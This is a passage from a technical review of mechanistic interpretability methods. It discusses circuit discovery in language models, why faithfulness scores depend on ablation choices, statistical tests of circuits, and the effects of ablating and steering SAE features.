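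For the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping. Rai and colleagues also had to specify the number of variants. When the method set the number of groups automatically, it typically produced ten groups for two or three variants. Someone who didn't already know the variants would probably get groups that are much harder to interpret.

Even the well-separated groups may partly reflect the prompts' wording. Names and letter labels are easy to tell apart without looking inside the model, and the researchers compared their groups only with random ones, not with groups based on the text. The circuits' faithfulness is more informative than the groups' contents because it depends on what the model does with the prompts.

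DCD doesn't assume that a task has only one mechanism, and it needs no labels for the variants, but it still requires a good deal of supervision. Someone has to choose the task and write the prompts, and each prompt needs a correct answer, at least one wrong answer for comparison, and a corrupted partner.

### A separate circuit for every prompt

Another way to avoid averaging is to trace each prompt separately and compare the circuits afterwards. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) does this with ACC++, which needs one forward pass and no contrasting prompts or transcoder. A person still chooses the target output, and the trace starts from the parts of the model that directly affect it.

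ACC++ mainly explains attention. For each attention head in the trace, it looks for the earlier parts of the model that made the head attend to a particular token. The head's score for the current position $d$ and an earlier position $s$ is a sum over pairs of directions:

$$A'_{ds} = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_d \cdot u_k)\,(v_k \cdot x_s)$$

Here $x_d$ and $x_s$ are the residual stream vectors at the two positions. The directions $u_k$ and $v_k$ and the strengths $\sigma_k$ come from the singular value decomposition of the matrix the head uses to compare positions.

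Because the residual stream is a running sum of component outputs, the method can treat an earlier component's output along one direction as a separate signal. It ranks these signals with integrated gradients and removes them in order until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges of the circuit, and the method repeats the process for the heads that produced them. On indirect object prompts in GPT-2 small, the circuits averaged 85 nodes and 154 edges.

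When Franco and colleagues clustered these circuits by their overlap, GPT-2's fell into two groups, depending on whether the right answer was the first or second name in the sentence. Pythia-160M's circuits formed smaller groups that followed the wording of the templates. The division between mechanisms can therefore differ from model to model, even on one simple task.

Rai and colleagues' transfer test partly supports the result for GPT-2. Their circuit for prompts with the right answer first scored 0.52 on prompts with the right answer second, compared with 0.85 for the circuit specific to those prompts. But the reverse test gave nearly equal scores of 0.55 and 0.59. The two circuits probably overlap substantially.

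One of the shared parts is a name mover, head 9 in layer 9 (counting from zero). Franco and colleagues compared a representative circuit from each group and found that this head received very different signals in the two circuits. When the answer was the second name, as in a sentence about "Jack and Kelly", four earlier heads marked "Kelly" with a signal that a language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". That signal would pick out the wrong name when the answer comes first. In those prompts, the head used signals with vaguer descriptions, such as words that repeat or mirror an earlier element. A circuit that listed only heads would not show this difference, because the same name mover appears in both cases.

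The evidence that the signals differ is stronger than the evidence for what they mean. A language model described each signal, using much the same method as for SAE features. A signal counted as interpretable if its description fitted passages where the signal was strong significantly more often than random passages. By this standard, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2-2B. This is a low bar, since a description can pass and still be wrong about many passages. Franco and colleagues call the interpretations suggestive.

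ACC++ also doesn't trace what caused an MLP to produce a signal, so it can miss steps inside MLPs. For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the researchers describe a circuit in Gemma-2-2B in which an attention head moves "Austin" from the position of "Dallas" to the end of the prompt. They describe no step that identifies Texas, although Patel and colleagues found features for the intermediate state in nearly all their graphs of similar questions in the same model. The MLPs may perform that step in a way ACC++ can't trace.

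The researchers also traced indirect object prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese in a multilingual model, mGPT. The circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language. Many components were the same across languages, but some signals between components were specific to one language. Circuits differed more between less closely related languages, with a correlation of 0.88 between circuit distance and genetic distance. But four languages give only six pairs, so this is weak evidence of a general pattern.

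### Shared parts and shared operations

If one head can do different jobs depending on its input, two prompts that use the same heads may not use the same mechanism. Different heads can also perform the same operation. In *Latent Assembly*, Chen, Zhang and Feng (2026) examined both possibilities in transformers compiled from known programs, so they could check their answers against the programs.

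They had 12 examples of operations that rearrange a sequence, such as reversing it or shifting it by two places. For each example, they fitted a linear map from the model's state before the operation to its state afterwards. For every pair of examples, they then tested whether one shared map predicted new cases as well as two separate maps did. If so, the method classed the two operations as the same.

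It made the right decision for all 66 pairs without any information about what the operations were. Comparing the attention heads involved gave the right answer for only 33. Always answering "different" would have been right for more than 50, so the overlap between heads was misleading here. But Chen and colleagues had designed the programs so that the same operation could take different physical routes. The result therefore doesn't show how often overlap misleads in ordinary language models.

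Their method needs more help with pretrained models. In one test on Qwen, they gave it eight unlabelled internal states from prompts that asked for one of four fields, such as a person's job, from either the first or the last record in a table. The method tried all 840 ways of arranging the states in a two-by-four grid, and the best arrangement correctly grouped them by record and by field. It left 3.5% of the variation unexplained, compared with 16.5% for the next best.

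However, the researchers wrote the task, specified the shape of the grid, and chose the examples from which the method learned its operations. The method therefore can't yet take ordinary text and sort it by the operations a model performs.

### Several mechanisms behind the answers to one prompt

A prompt can have many possible continuations, but an attribution graph explains only the one a person selects. Another answer with the same meaning might depend on different features. In *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, Cho, Roh and Kim (2026) sampled many answers and clustered them instead of choosing a target. They used 300 questions from AmbigQA, a collection of questions with more than one reasonable interpretation. For each question, they sampled 500 different answers of at most 20 tokens from Qwen3-8B.

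Two vectors represented each answer. The first, produced by a separate language model, represented the answer's meaning. The second used single-layer transcoders to describe how features in the prompt contributed to the answer. It had one entry for each active feature at each prompt token, equal to the feature's strength times the gradient of the answer tokens' logits, averaged over the answer.

The clustering method then looks for groups that minimise

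$$\mathcal{L} = H(C) + \beta_e D^{(e)} + \beta_a D^{(a)}, \qquad H(C) = -\sum_k P_k \log P_k$$

where $P_k$ is the share of the total probability held by the answers in cluster $k$. The entropy $H(C)$ is zero when there is only one cluster and generally rises as there are more. $D^{(e)}$ and $D^{(a)}$ measure how far the answers are, on average, from the centre of their cluster in meaning and in attribution. The formula therefore balances having few clusters against describing each answer accurately, an idea taken from the theory of data compression, where it is called a rate-distortion trade-off.

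The setting $\beta$ controls the overall importance of accuracy, and $\gamma$ controls the share of that importance given to meaning, so that $\beta_e = \gamma\beta$ and $\beta_a = (1-\gamma)\beta$. The method starts with one cluster, then splits or removes clusters whenever doing so lowers the total.

Suppose a cluster holds half the probability and could split into two equal parts. In natural logarithms, the split would raise the entropy by 0.5 × 0.69 ≈ 0.35. With $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, each distortion has a weight of 0.5, so the split is worthwhile only if their sum falls by more than 0.69.

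At these settings, the average distortion in the experiment was 0.18 for meaning and 9.15 for attribution. Reducing the meaning distortion to zero would lower the total by only 0.09. Meaning and attribution have equal weights in the formula, but their scales differ so much that attribution largely determines the clusters.

When asked "Who sang the song 'If god was one of us?'", Qwen made up many different performers. At a low $\beta$, the method found three clusters, which differed in how the answer was formatted and whether it named a singer or described a band. Each cluster contained many different names. Raising $\beta$ produced five clusters and then nine, mostly by dividing the earlier ones. The features that separated the clusters seem to relate more to the form of the answer than to which performer the model named.

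### How well the clusters hold up

Cho and colleagues compared their method with k-means on meaning alone and on attribution alone. They chose the number of k-means clusters so that the entropy was about the same. Their method had the lowest combined distortion in 94% of settings. At $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the results were:

| Method | Entropy | Meaning distortion | Attribution distortion | Combined |
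|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint clustering | 1.87 | 0.18 | 9.15 | 4.66 |
| K-means on meaning | 1.83 | 0.13 | 42.07 | 21.10 |
| K-means on attribution | 1.83 | 0.18 | 29.48 | 14.83 |

This large apparent advantage is probably weak evidence about the quality of the groups. At another setting, joint clustering put nearly all the answers to a question into one cluster and had an attribution distortion of 18.85. In the matching comparison, k-means on attribution had more clusters but a distortion of 45.08. Splitting a cluster can't increase this distortion when the centres are medians, as in joint clustering. K-means uses averages as centres, which suit this measure badly, so much of the gap may come from where the centres are rather than how the answers are grouped.

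The steering experiment is a better test. For each cluster, Cho and colleagues took its most central answer and selected the 5 or 10 prompt features with the largest attributions. To promote the cluster, they doubled the features that supported the answer and set those that opposed it to zero. To suppress it, they did the opposite. They also tried weaker versions of both changes. They measured the effects on the logits of up to ten answers from the cluster.

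They compared the results with features from a randomly chosen answer in the same cluster, and with features from the central answer of a cluster based only on meaning. At $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, they found:

| Source of the features | Correlation between steering strength and effect | Effect of suppression | Effect of promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central answer, joint cluster | 0.33 | −1.80 | +0.63 |
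| Random answer, joint cluster | 0.15 | −1.13 | +0.20 |
| Central answer, meaning-only cluster | −0.02 | −0.38 | −0.51 |

In all nine combinations of settings, correlations were highest for central answers from joint clusters (0.21–0.39), lower for random answers from those clusters (0.12–0.23), and lowest for meaning-only clusters (−0.13 to 0.05). In two settings, however, features from a random answer suppressed the cluster more strongly than features from the central answer.

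The answers in one cluster said that a production company had paid for the work on a home renovation show. Promoting the features of the central answer raised the average logit of other answers in the cluster by 0.598, compared with 0.068 for the features of a random answer. The central answer's features can therefore affect other wordings of the same idea, which we couldn't learn from explaining a single output.

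The effects are modest, however. With a correlation of about 0.3, steering strength predicts the result only loosely. The effects in the table are also sums over several answers, so the change for each answer is smaller.

A more basic limitation is that the measure compares the tokens of a cluster's answers with the average token in the vocabulary, not with the answers in other clusters. Features that make *every* answer more likely would therefore score well, even if they didn't favour one cluster over another. The researchers also didn't steer with features from clusters based on attribution alone. Attribution has so much influence on the joint clusters that this comparison is needed to show whether including meaning makes any difference.

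## Why different circuits can pass the same faithfulness test

Researchers mostly judge a circuit by its faithfulness, whether they found it with contrasting pairs, from a cluster of predictions or on a single prompt. A circuit with a high score can produce the behaviour, but other circuits may be able to produce it too. If either of two separate routes through the model is enough for the right answer, a circuit containing only the first route and a circuit containing only the second both have a faithfulness of 1.0, even though they share no components.

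A completeness test exposes this redundancy. But suppose a model has three routes, A, B and C, and needs any two of them:

| Circuit | Faithfulness of the circuit | Faithfulness of the rest of the model |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.0 | 0 |
| A and C | 1.0 | 0 |
| B and C | 1.0 | 0 |

All three circuits pass both tests, but none of them shows the right explanation of this model, which is that any two routes are enough.

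### How the ablation changes the score

The score also depends on how researchers carry out the test. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same ablation procedure. They then retested the 26-head circuit for indirect object identification. Wang and colleagues had obtained their score of 87% by replacing whole heads with averages over three-name sentences. Miller and colleagues kept the circuit the same and changed only the test:

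| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Use values from another sentence instead of averages | Lower, though not significantly so for edges |
| Stop distinguishing between token positions | Lower |
| Average over more three-name sentences | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

The last change is a detail of the arithmetic, but it can alter the score substantially. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are both 2. Dividing the circuit's total by the model's gives 4/5, or 80%. Averaging the two prompts' percentages, 50% and 200%, gives 125%.

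Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of edges and token positions, so ablating edges at specific positions is the closest test of their claim. On this test, the circuit's median score was well over 100%. Scores also varied widely between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. An average near 100% can therefore result from scores well above 100% on some prompts and below it on others.

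Sometimes the ablation itself supplies a wrong answer. One circuit in Pythia-2.8B identifies which of three sports an athlete plays. When Miller and colleagues replaced the values in the rest of the model with those from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, the circuit's accuracy was 0%, worse than guessing. This result doesn't refute the original researchers, who only wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact.

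Even in a network whose program is known, the correct circuit depends on the ablation. Miller and colleagues examined a small transformer compiled to calculate the proportion of tokens so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only information about token positions. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the edge appears necessary. Substituting values from another sequence preserves it, because the positions are the same, so the edge appears unnecessary. Three automatic methods, including ACDC, had seemed to miss part of the true circuit, but they recovered it perfectly once the researchers defined the true circuit with the same kind of ablation as the methods used.

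Miller and colleagues concluded that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Zero ablation can show how GPT-2 comes to produce a name at all, whereas replacing activations with their averages over similar sentences only shows how it selects which name.

Later results confirm that these choices affect scores, but not always in the same direction. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied circuits for copying a word sequence in Pythia models. They tested the edges common to several circuits and found that accuracy was 0.22 to 0.85 higher when they kept every outgoing edge of the components involved than when they kept only those edges. Miller and colleagues had found the reverse, with higher scores for edges than for whole heads. The extra edges can carry useful information or signals that work against the answer, so neither test is always stricter.

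Circuits of SAE features have the same difficulty. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), a feature circuit in Pythia-70M scored 3.48 on one type of temporarily ambiguous sentence. Two circuits in Gemma scored 0.07 and 0.23.

### Statistical tests of a circuit

A faithfulness score has no natural threshold for passing. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) replaces the score with statistical tests, three of which are strict.

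The equivalence test compares the circuit's score $s(C(x))$ with the full model's score $s(M(x))$ on each example. If the two are equally good, each should win about half the time:

$$\left|P\big(s(C(x)) > s(M(x))\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| < \epsilon$$

With the researchers' choice of $\epsilon = 0.1$, the circuit has to outperform the model on between 40% and 60% of prompts. The test measures how often the circuit is worse, not by how much, so a circuit with a logit difference of 3.49 on every prompt would fail if the model's were always 3.50.

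The independence test removes the circuit from the model. If the circuit contained everything relevant to the task, the remaining model's scores should be statistically independent of the full model's scores.

The minimality test looks for unnecessary edges. For each edge $e$, it measures the average change in score when that edge alone is missing:

$$\delta(e, C) = \mathbb{E}\,\big|s(C(x)) - s(C_{-e}(x))\big|$$

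Shi and colleagues then added random paths to the circuit, assumed these were useless, and measured the effect of removing edges from them. Removing a real edge should have a larger effect than removing at least 90% of these random ones.

The tests covered six circuits. Two were from compiled transformers, and two were from small trained ones: an induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence, and a docstring circuit, which predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. The other two were GPT-2's circuits for identifying indirect objects and for choosing a later year.

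| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect objects | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Neither of the GPT-2 circuits passed any strict test. About half the edges in the later-year circuit and a fifth of those in the indirect object circuit could be removed with little effect on faithfulness. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test detected no significant problem, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these tests miss real problems.

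Their sufficiency test is easier to pass because it compares a circuit with random circuits instead of the full model. Both GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, but even random circuits that large are a weak baseline. If a task needs 100 particular edges and a random circuit includes each with 90% probability, the circuit will include all 100 only about 0.003% of the time. The test shows that the GPT-2 circuits are far from arbitrary, but not that they are the only good ones.

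### Counting the circuits in small networks

In a small enough network, researchers can check every possible circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer on every example.

They then tried to explain each circuit by assigning a logical operation to every neuron. XOR can be described as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", which use different intermediate steps. On average, 535.8 assignments matched each circuit's activations. They also started with two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that, when altered, behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, with 159 matches in total.

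As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found through circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. These totals may exaggerate the disagreement, since two circuits that differ by one harmless connection count separately. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, at least up to four operations. That is mildly encouraging for language models, which have to use the same parts for many tasks, but the researchers couldn't count circuits in models that large.

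Méloux and colleagues also question whether an explanation has to be unique. If someone only wants to predict or control a model's behaviour, several explanations may work equally well, but a claim that the model uses one particular algorithm needs stronger evidence.

### Two circuits with little in common

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for different circuits in GPT-2. They found one circuit by optimisation, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing its edges. They set everything outside a circuit to zero and counted an answer as correct if the right name was more likely than the wrong one.

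On the indirect-object task, the researchers found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that both had 100% accuracy. The circuits shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of their combined edges. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. Removing either circuit from the model reduced accuracy to about 46%, slightly below chance, so both circuits also passed a completeness test. Pairs of circuits for other tasks overlapped by between 5% and 11%.

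Twenty circuits for identifying indirect objects, averaging 929 edges each, had only 11 edges in common. Those 11 edges look like a small core, at least for circuits that have to work with everything else set to zero, although Chen and colleagues argue that there is no common core. Twenty random circuits of this size would almost certainly share no edges, and the 11 edges alone gave the right answer over 90% of the time.

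The team extracted a three-edge circuit from those 11 edges, and it was right 86.7% of the time. It runs from the input through the first MLP to one attention head, and from there to the output. Wang and colleagues had identified this head as one that pushes against the right answer. A likely explanation is that, without its query and key inputs, the head attends equally to every token. It then suppresses each name according to how often it appears, so "John", which appears twice, gets a lower score than "Mary". If so, the circuit solves the task by counting names, and its accuracy is weak evidence of how the full model solves it.

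The full model's accuracy stayed above 99% when the team removed any one of the three edges, so no single edge is essential to it. But without all three, the search found no circuit for the whole task with an accuracy above 80%. It did find good circuits when the team separated the prompts by the order of the names. Within each of those groups, though, the right answer is always in the same position, first or second, so a circuit could succeed by using position alone.

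The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, different circuits for one task must exist. If each edge adds a roughly fixed amount to the output, many sets of edges will have almost the same total. For example, there are 184,756 ways to choose 10 edges from 20. If each edge contributes between 0 and 1, every total lies between 0 and 10. If we divide that range into 10,000 equal intervals, at least one interval must contain the totals of 19 or more sets. If such small differences in the total don't change the model's answer, it will give the same answer with any of those sets. This shows that the sets can replace one another in a test, but not that the model computes the answer in 19 ways.

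Some of the variety among circuits arises because the test is too easy, and a more demanding test makes them more alike. Chen and colleagues also tried edge pruning, the optimisation method of Bhaskar and colleagues. The lowest overlap between any two circuits was 6% when they only had to favour the right name, and 34% when they had to reproduce the model's whole output distribution.

### Whether different edges mean different mechanisms

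Bayat Makou and colleagues tested directly whether circuits with different edges work differently. In their copying task, the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, and has to predict D. The task had five conditions: words from each of four frequency bands, and a mixed control group. They ran ACDC three times for each condition in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

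Circuits for the same word-frequency band had slightly more edges in common than circuits for different bands, but this is weak evidence that the circuits depend on word frequency. In the largest model, the overlap was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands, so even two circuits for the same band were mostly different. Only 1–2% of the edges unique to one band appeared in all three runs.

The team then added each band's unique edges to the edges common to all conditions. The resulting accuracy gain on other bands was 81–97% of the gain on the band the edges came from. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered almost all of the full circuits' accuracy. The differences between circuits therefore seem to come mostly from ACDC selecting among interchangeable edges. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave similar results.

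In another test, the researchers copied the residual stream at the final position from one prompt into another. The model then usually gave the first prompt's answer, and did so equally often whether or not the two prompts used words from the same frequency band. This is weaker evidence, because the transfer worked best in late layers, where the model may already have computed the answer. It shows that the model stores answers in the same form for common and rare words, but not that it finds them in the same way.

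To check that their approach could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two rules, copying from the prompt when given one cue and using a memorised table when given another. Separate ablations confirmed that six of the models used different parts for the two rules. In those models, edges unique to one rule's circuit gave no benefit on the other rule. Copying and memorised lookup are very different, though, so the approach could still miss subtler distinctions. The researchers also didn't examine differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

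Low overlap is therefore poor evidence of separate mechanisms. Failure to transfer is better evidence, as with the few task variants in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* whose circuits didn't transfer in either direction. Testing transfer between prompts of the same kind can't show whether Chen and colleagues' circuits use separate mechanisms, because all of them were optimised for the same prompts. A better test would change the prompts so that possible shortcuts fail. For example, if both names appeared twice, a circuit couldn't pick between them by counting names.

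### Consistency and specificity

A faithful circuit can also reveal little about a particular task. Li and Subramani (2026) proposed two further requirements in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. A circuit should be consistent, meaning that mostly the same parts matter from one example to the next. It should also be specific, meaning that removing it harms its own task more than others.

They studied six tasks, including addition, indirect objects and school science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of parts with the highest attribution scores. The task's circuit contained the parts selected for at least half the examples. They measured consistency as the share of each example's parts that belonged to this common circuit. For specificity, they compared the fall in accuracy from ablating the task's own circuit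 with the average fall from ablating other tasks' circuits:

| Parts | Scoring method | Median consistency | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | Averaged gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLPs | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | Averaged gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | Relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of attention heads and MLPs are consistent but barely specific to a task. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were whole MLPs. The model uses these components to process almost any text, so removing them would probably hurt performance on any task.

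Circuits of neurons are specific but inconsistent. The inconsistency may be partly due to their size. Ten percent of the neurons in these models is at least 22,900, whereas Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 for subject–verb agreement. Many of the selected neurons probably contribute little and change from example to example. But even when Li and Subramani selected only the top 1%, circuits of neurons were still much less consistent than circuits of whole components.

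In Gemma-2-2B, circuits made of SAE features were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent, so SAE features did not solve the problem. When researchers build circuits from raw text, they average feature scores over a cluster of examples. If few features recur across the cluster, the average circuit may describe few of the examples well.

In one comparison, the scoring method affected the circuit more than the task did. Circuits of heads and MLPs for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23 between the two scoring methods, while circuits for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56 when both were found with averaged gradients.

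### A shared benchmark

Researchers need a common test to compare methods fairly. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) covers four tasks and five models. One of its two tracks, the circuit track, measures faithfulness at many circuit sizes and takes the area under the resulting curve, so a method scores well if even its small circuits are faithful. Attribution methods and methods that optimise a mask over the model's parts did best.

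The variable track tests whether a method can find where a model represents a chosen quantity, such as the digit to carry in a sum. Researchers change that quantity inside the model and check whether the output changes as expected. Distributed alignment search, which uses supervision to learn the relevant directions, performed best. SAE features did no better than ordinary neurons. This is disappointing for unsupervised features, although the test favours methods that are given the target quantity in advance.

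*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes an open competition with the same two tracks. Successful entries on the circuit track combined several methods or filtered out parts with unstable effects. On the variable track, nonlinear methods improved results substantially. But a more flexible method can also fit a quantity that the model doesn't use, so these gains need checking on new inputs.

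The benchmark has a public leaderboard, and researchers were still using it as a reference in 2026. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a version of the averaged-gradient method as the best on average in the benchmark's circuit track. But in their own copying task, with circuits the same size as ACDC's, that method reached only 2–15% accuracy in the four larger models, compared with 88–96% for ACDC. A method's rank on the benchmark is therefore an unreliable guide to how it will do on a new task, let alone on clusters from raw text.

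### Testing a circuit without a labelled task

All of these tests are harder when a circuit comes from a cluster of unlabelled predictions. The indirect object task has a right name, a wrong name and an agreed way to remove the clue. A cluster from raw text has only the word that came next, with no specific wrong answer to compare it with and no contrasting sentence.

Researchers don't need a correct answer if they compare the circuit's output with the full model's output using KL divergence, as ACDC does. But Bayat Makou and colleagues still had to create a corrupted version of each prompt, which they did by replacing the repeated words. They could do this only because they already knew that repetition was the clue.

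An average over a set of texts can replace a corrupted prompt, but two reasonable choices of texts can test different claims. In the cluster where the next word is always "to", averaging over the cluster itself preserves whatever its examples have in common, so even an empty circuit might predict "to". Averaging over ordinary text removes more of that shared signal, so the circuit has to include the parts that produce it.

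Clusters with a single answer have another weakness. A circuit that always predicts "to" would look faithful on every member of this cluster, including new ones. Researchers should therefore also run it on sentences where the full model predicts something else. Several other tests need no labels:

- Find the circuit on one part of the cluster and measure KL divergence on the rest, with random circuits of the same size for comparison.
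- Repeat the search on different samples and keep only the edges that recur. In the copying task, keeping edges found in most runs raised accuracy by about five percentage points.
- Remove the circuit and check whether predictions in its own cluster suffer more than those in other clusters.
- Run the circuits from two clusters on each other's examples. If both work equally well, the clusters may share a mechanism.
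- Repeat the ablations with several kinds of replacement value, including adversarial ones, and report the worst result as well as the average.

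## What happens when single features are switched off or amplified

The nodes of a circuit usually get their labels from the texts that activate them. These labels describe when a feature is active, but not what it does.

A feature can predict a text's topic almost perfectly and still have no effect on the model's output. Suppose a feature is active on nearly every legal text and almost nowhere else. Its direction in a two-dimensional residual stream is (1, 0), and later layers use only the second coordinate. If the activation on a contract is (3, 2), ablating the feature changes it to (0, 2). The later layers still receive 2, so the output stays the same. If the second coordinate also tends to be high on legal texts, the feature will correlate with legal wording in the output without causing it.

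### What activation statistics leave open

Researchers often choose features whose activations track a behaviour, then steer with them or ablate them. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that activation statistics of this kind cannot in general determine what an intervention will do. They measure the intervention's effect with a gradient-based attribution score, averaged over prompts.

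For the proof, let $F(x)$ be the output measure when the model's activations are $x$, and take a direction $\zeta$ along which the activations never vary in the data. If $x_1$ is one of the observed activations, define a second response function

$$F_\zeta(x) = F(x) + \zeta^{\top}(x - x_1)$$

The extra term is zero for every observed activation, so both functions produce the same data, and therefore the same correlations, significance tests and linear probes. But if the intervention moves the activations along $\zeta$ on average, its effect differs between the two functions. Scaling or reversing $\zeta$ can give this difference any value, so the data are compatible with any effect.

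This result applies only when an intervention moves the activations in a direction the data don't cover. The interventions in the experiments nearly always did, but Guo and colleagues analysed prompts in groups of at most eleven, whose activations can vary in at most ten directions. A larger and more varied sample would cover more directions. Anyone with access to the model can also resolve the ambiguity by computing the gradient.

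Correlations can mislead even in directions the data do cover. Guo and colleagues fitted a linear probe, which predicts the output from a feature's strength, and split its error into three parts. The first comes from curvature, because the average slope across prompts can differ from the slope at any one prompt. The second comes from other parts of the activation that vary with the feature, as in the legal example. The third affects ablations and arises when the size of the change and the model's sensitivity to it vary together.

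The researchers tested this on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, with tasks such as naming a country's capital or subtracting two-digit numbers. When they steered in small steps, the attribution score matched the real effect almost exactly, while the probe's prediction was typically 130 to 400 times too large. When they ablated single features, the gradient predicted the direction of the effect correctly in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for the probe. The probe did worse than chance partly because the researchers counted a prediction of zero as wrong. It read only the last token, and many features that mattered were active only on earlier tokens.

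In one example, Gemma-2-9B assigned a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that an observational method ranked first barely changed this probability, while ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. The researchers picked this example after seeing the overall results, so it illustrates the mismatch between rank and effect but is not independent evidence for it.

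On new prompts, ablating sets of features chosen by attribution score had larger effects than ablating sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe slopes, for every model and task. Choosing by attribution score also beat a more elaborate observational method in three of the four models, the exception being Gemma-2-2B.

Guo and colleagues recommend using activation statistics to find candidate features, then computing the attribution score for the exact intervention planned. Computing the score takes one backward pass per prompt and requires a target answer. The score also works only for moderate changes. At five times a feature's highest observed activation, the real effect usually differed from the prediction by more than half, so researchers have to test strong steering directly.

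### Ablating features for single words

Features that respond to a single word are a good test of whether ablation matters, because removing one should lower that word's logit. Cho and colleagues ablated these features, which they call single-token features, at 208 layers in seven combinations of model and SAE family. For comparison, they ablated random features from the same SAE whose average activation was within a factor of two of the single-token feature's.

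| Model | SAE family | Layers with a significant effect | Features whose word kept a similar rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | 71% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 68% |
| Gemma-2-9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | 62% |
| Gemma-3-1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | 91% |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | 96% |

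The effect was significant in 178 of the 208 layers after correction for the number of tests, but it was often small. For ordinary nouns, which made up about half the features, the logit fell by 0.063 on average, which lowers the word's odds by about 6%. For numbers it fell by 0.52, which lowers the odds by about 41%. The effect also varied with depth. In Gemma-2-2B with GemmaScope, the average fall was 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 in the last quarter. Ablating features in early layers instead caused more disruption in the layers that followed.

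Some of this effect could come from how Cho and colleagues chose the features. They looked for directions that closely matched a word's embedding, and removing such a direction may lower the word's logit regardless of the feature's role. They therefore also compared these features with others that matched an embedding equally well, and the effect remained significant in eight of nine tests.

A less obvious limitation is that the logit was measured at positions where the feature was active, which are mostly positions where the word has just appeared. A lower logit for "contract" right after "contract" means the model is less likely to repeat the word. It doesn't show that the model has become worse at predicting what comes next.

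### Redundant or irrelevant

The last column of the table shows how often the word's rank among the model's predictions, read from the same layer, stayed similar after the ablation. With LlamaScope, this happened for nearly all features. Cho and colleagues take this as a sign of redundancy, meaning that other features carry the same information. It could also mean that each feature contributes little to begin with.

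Ablating one feature at a time can't distinguish these explanations, because either of two interchangeable features can look irrelevant while the other remains. The attribution score can also miss both if the response of later layers has levelled off. The legal feature would give the same null results, but removing it together with any other feature would have no more effect than removing the other feature alone. Researchers therefore need to ablate features in groups. They can't try every group, since 100 active features form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, but they can sensibly start with features that have similar labels or directions.

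The cause of the LlamaScope result is also uncertain. Cho and colleagues tested these SAEs only on Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, so the redundancy could come from the language models. But comparisons within the same Gemma models show that the SAE matters. For 627 matched words, ablating BatchTopK features had larger effects than ablating GemmaScope features. A smaller comparison that changed only the activation function found the opposite, which suggests that other training choices caused the difference. Anyone who switches SAEs should therefore repeat the ablations.

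### Steering compared with simpler methods

Steering tests whether amplifying a feature has the effect its label implies. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAE features with prompting, finetuning and several supervised methods for finding a direction. They took 500 concepts from existing SAE feature labels for each of four layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The model then had to follow ordinary instructions while each method pushed it to mention a concept.

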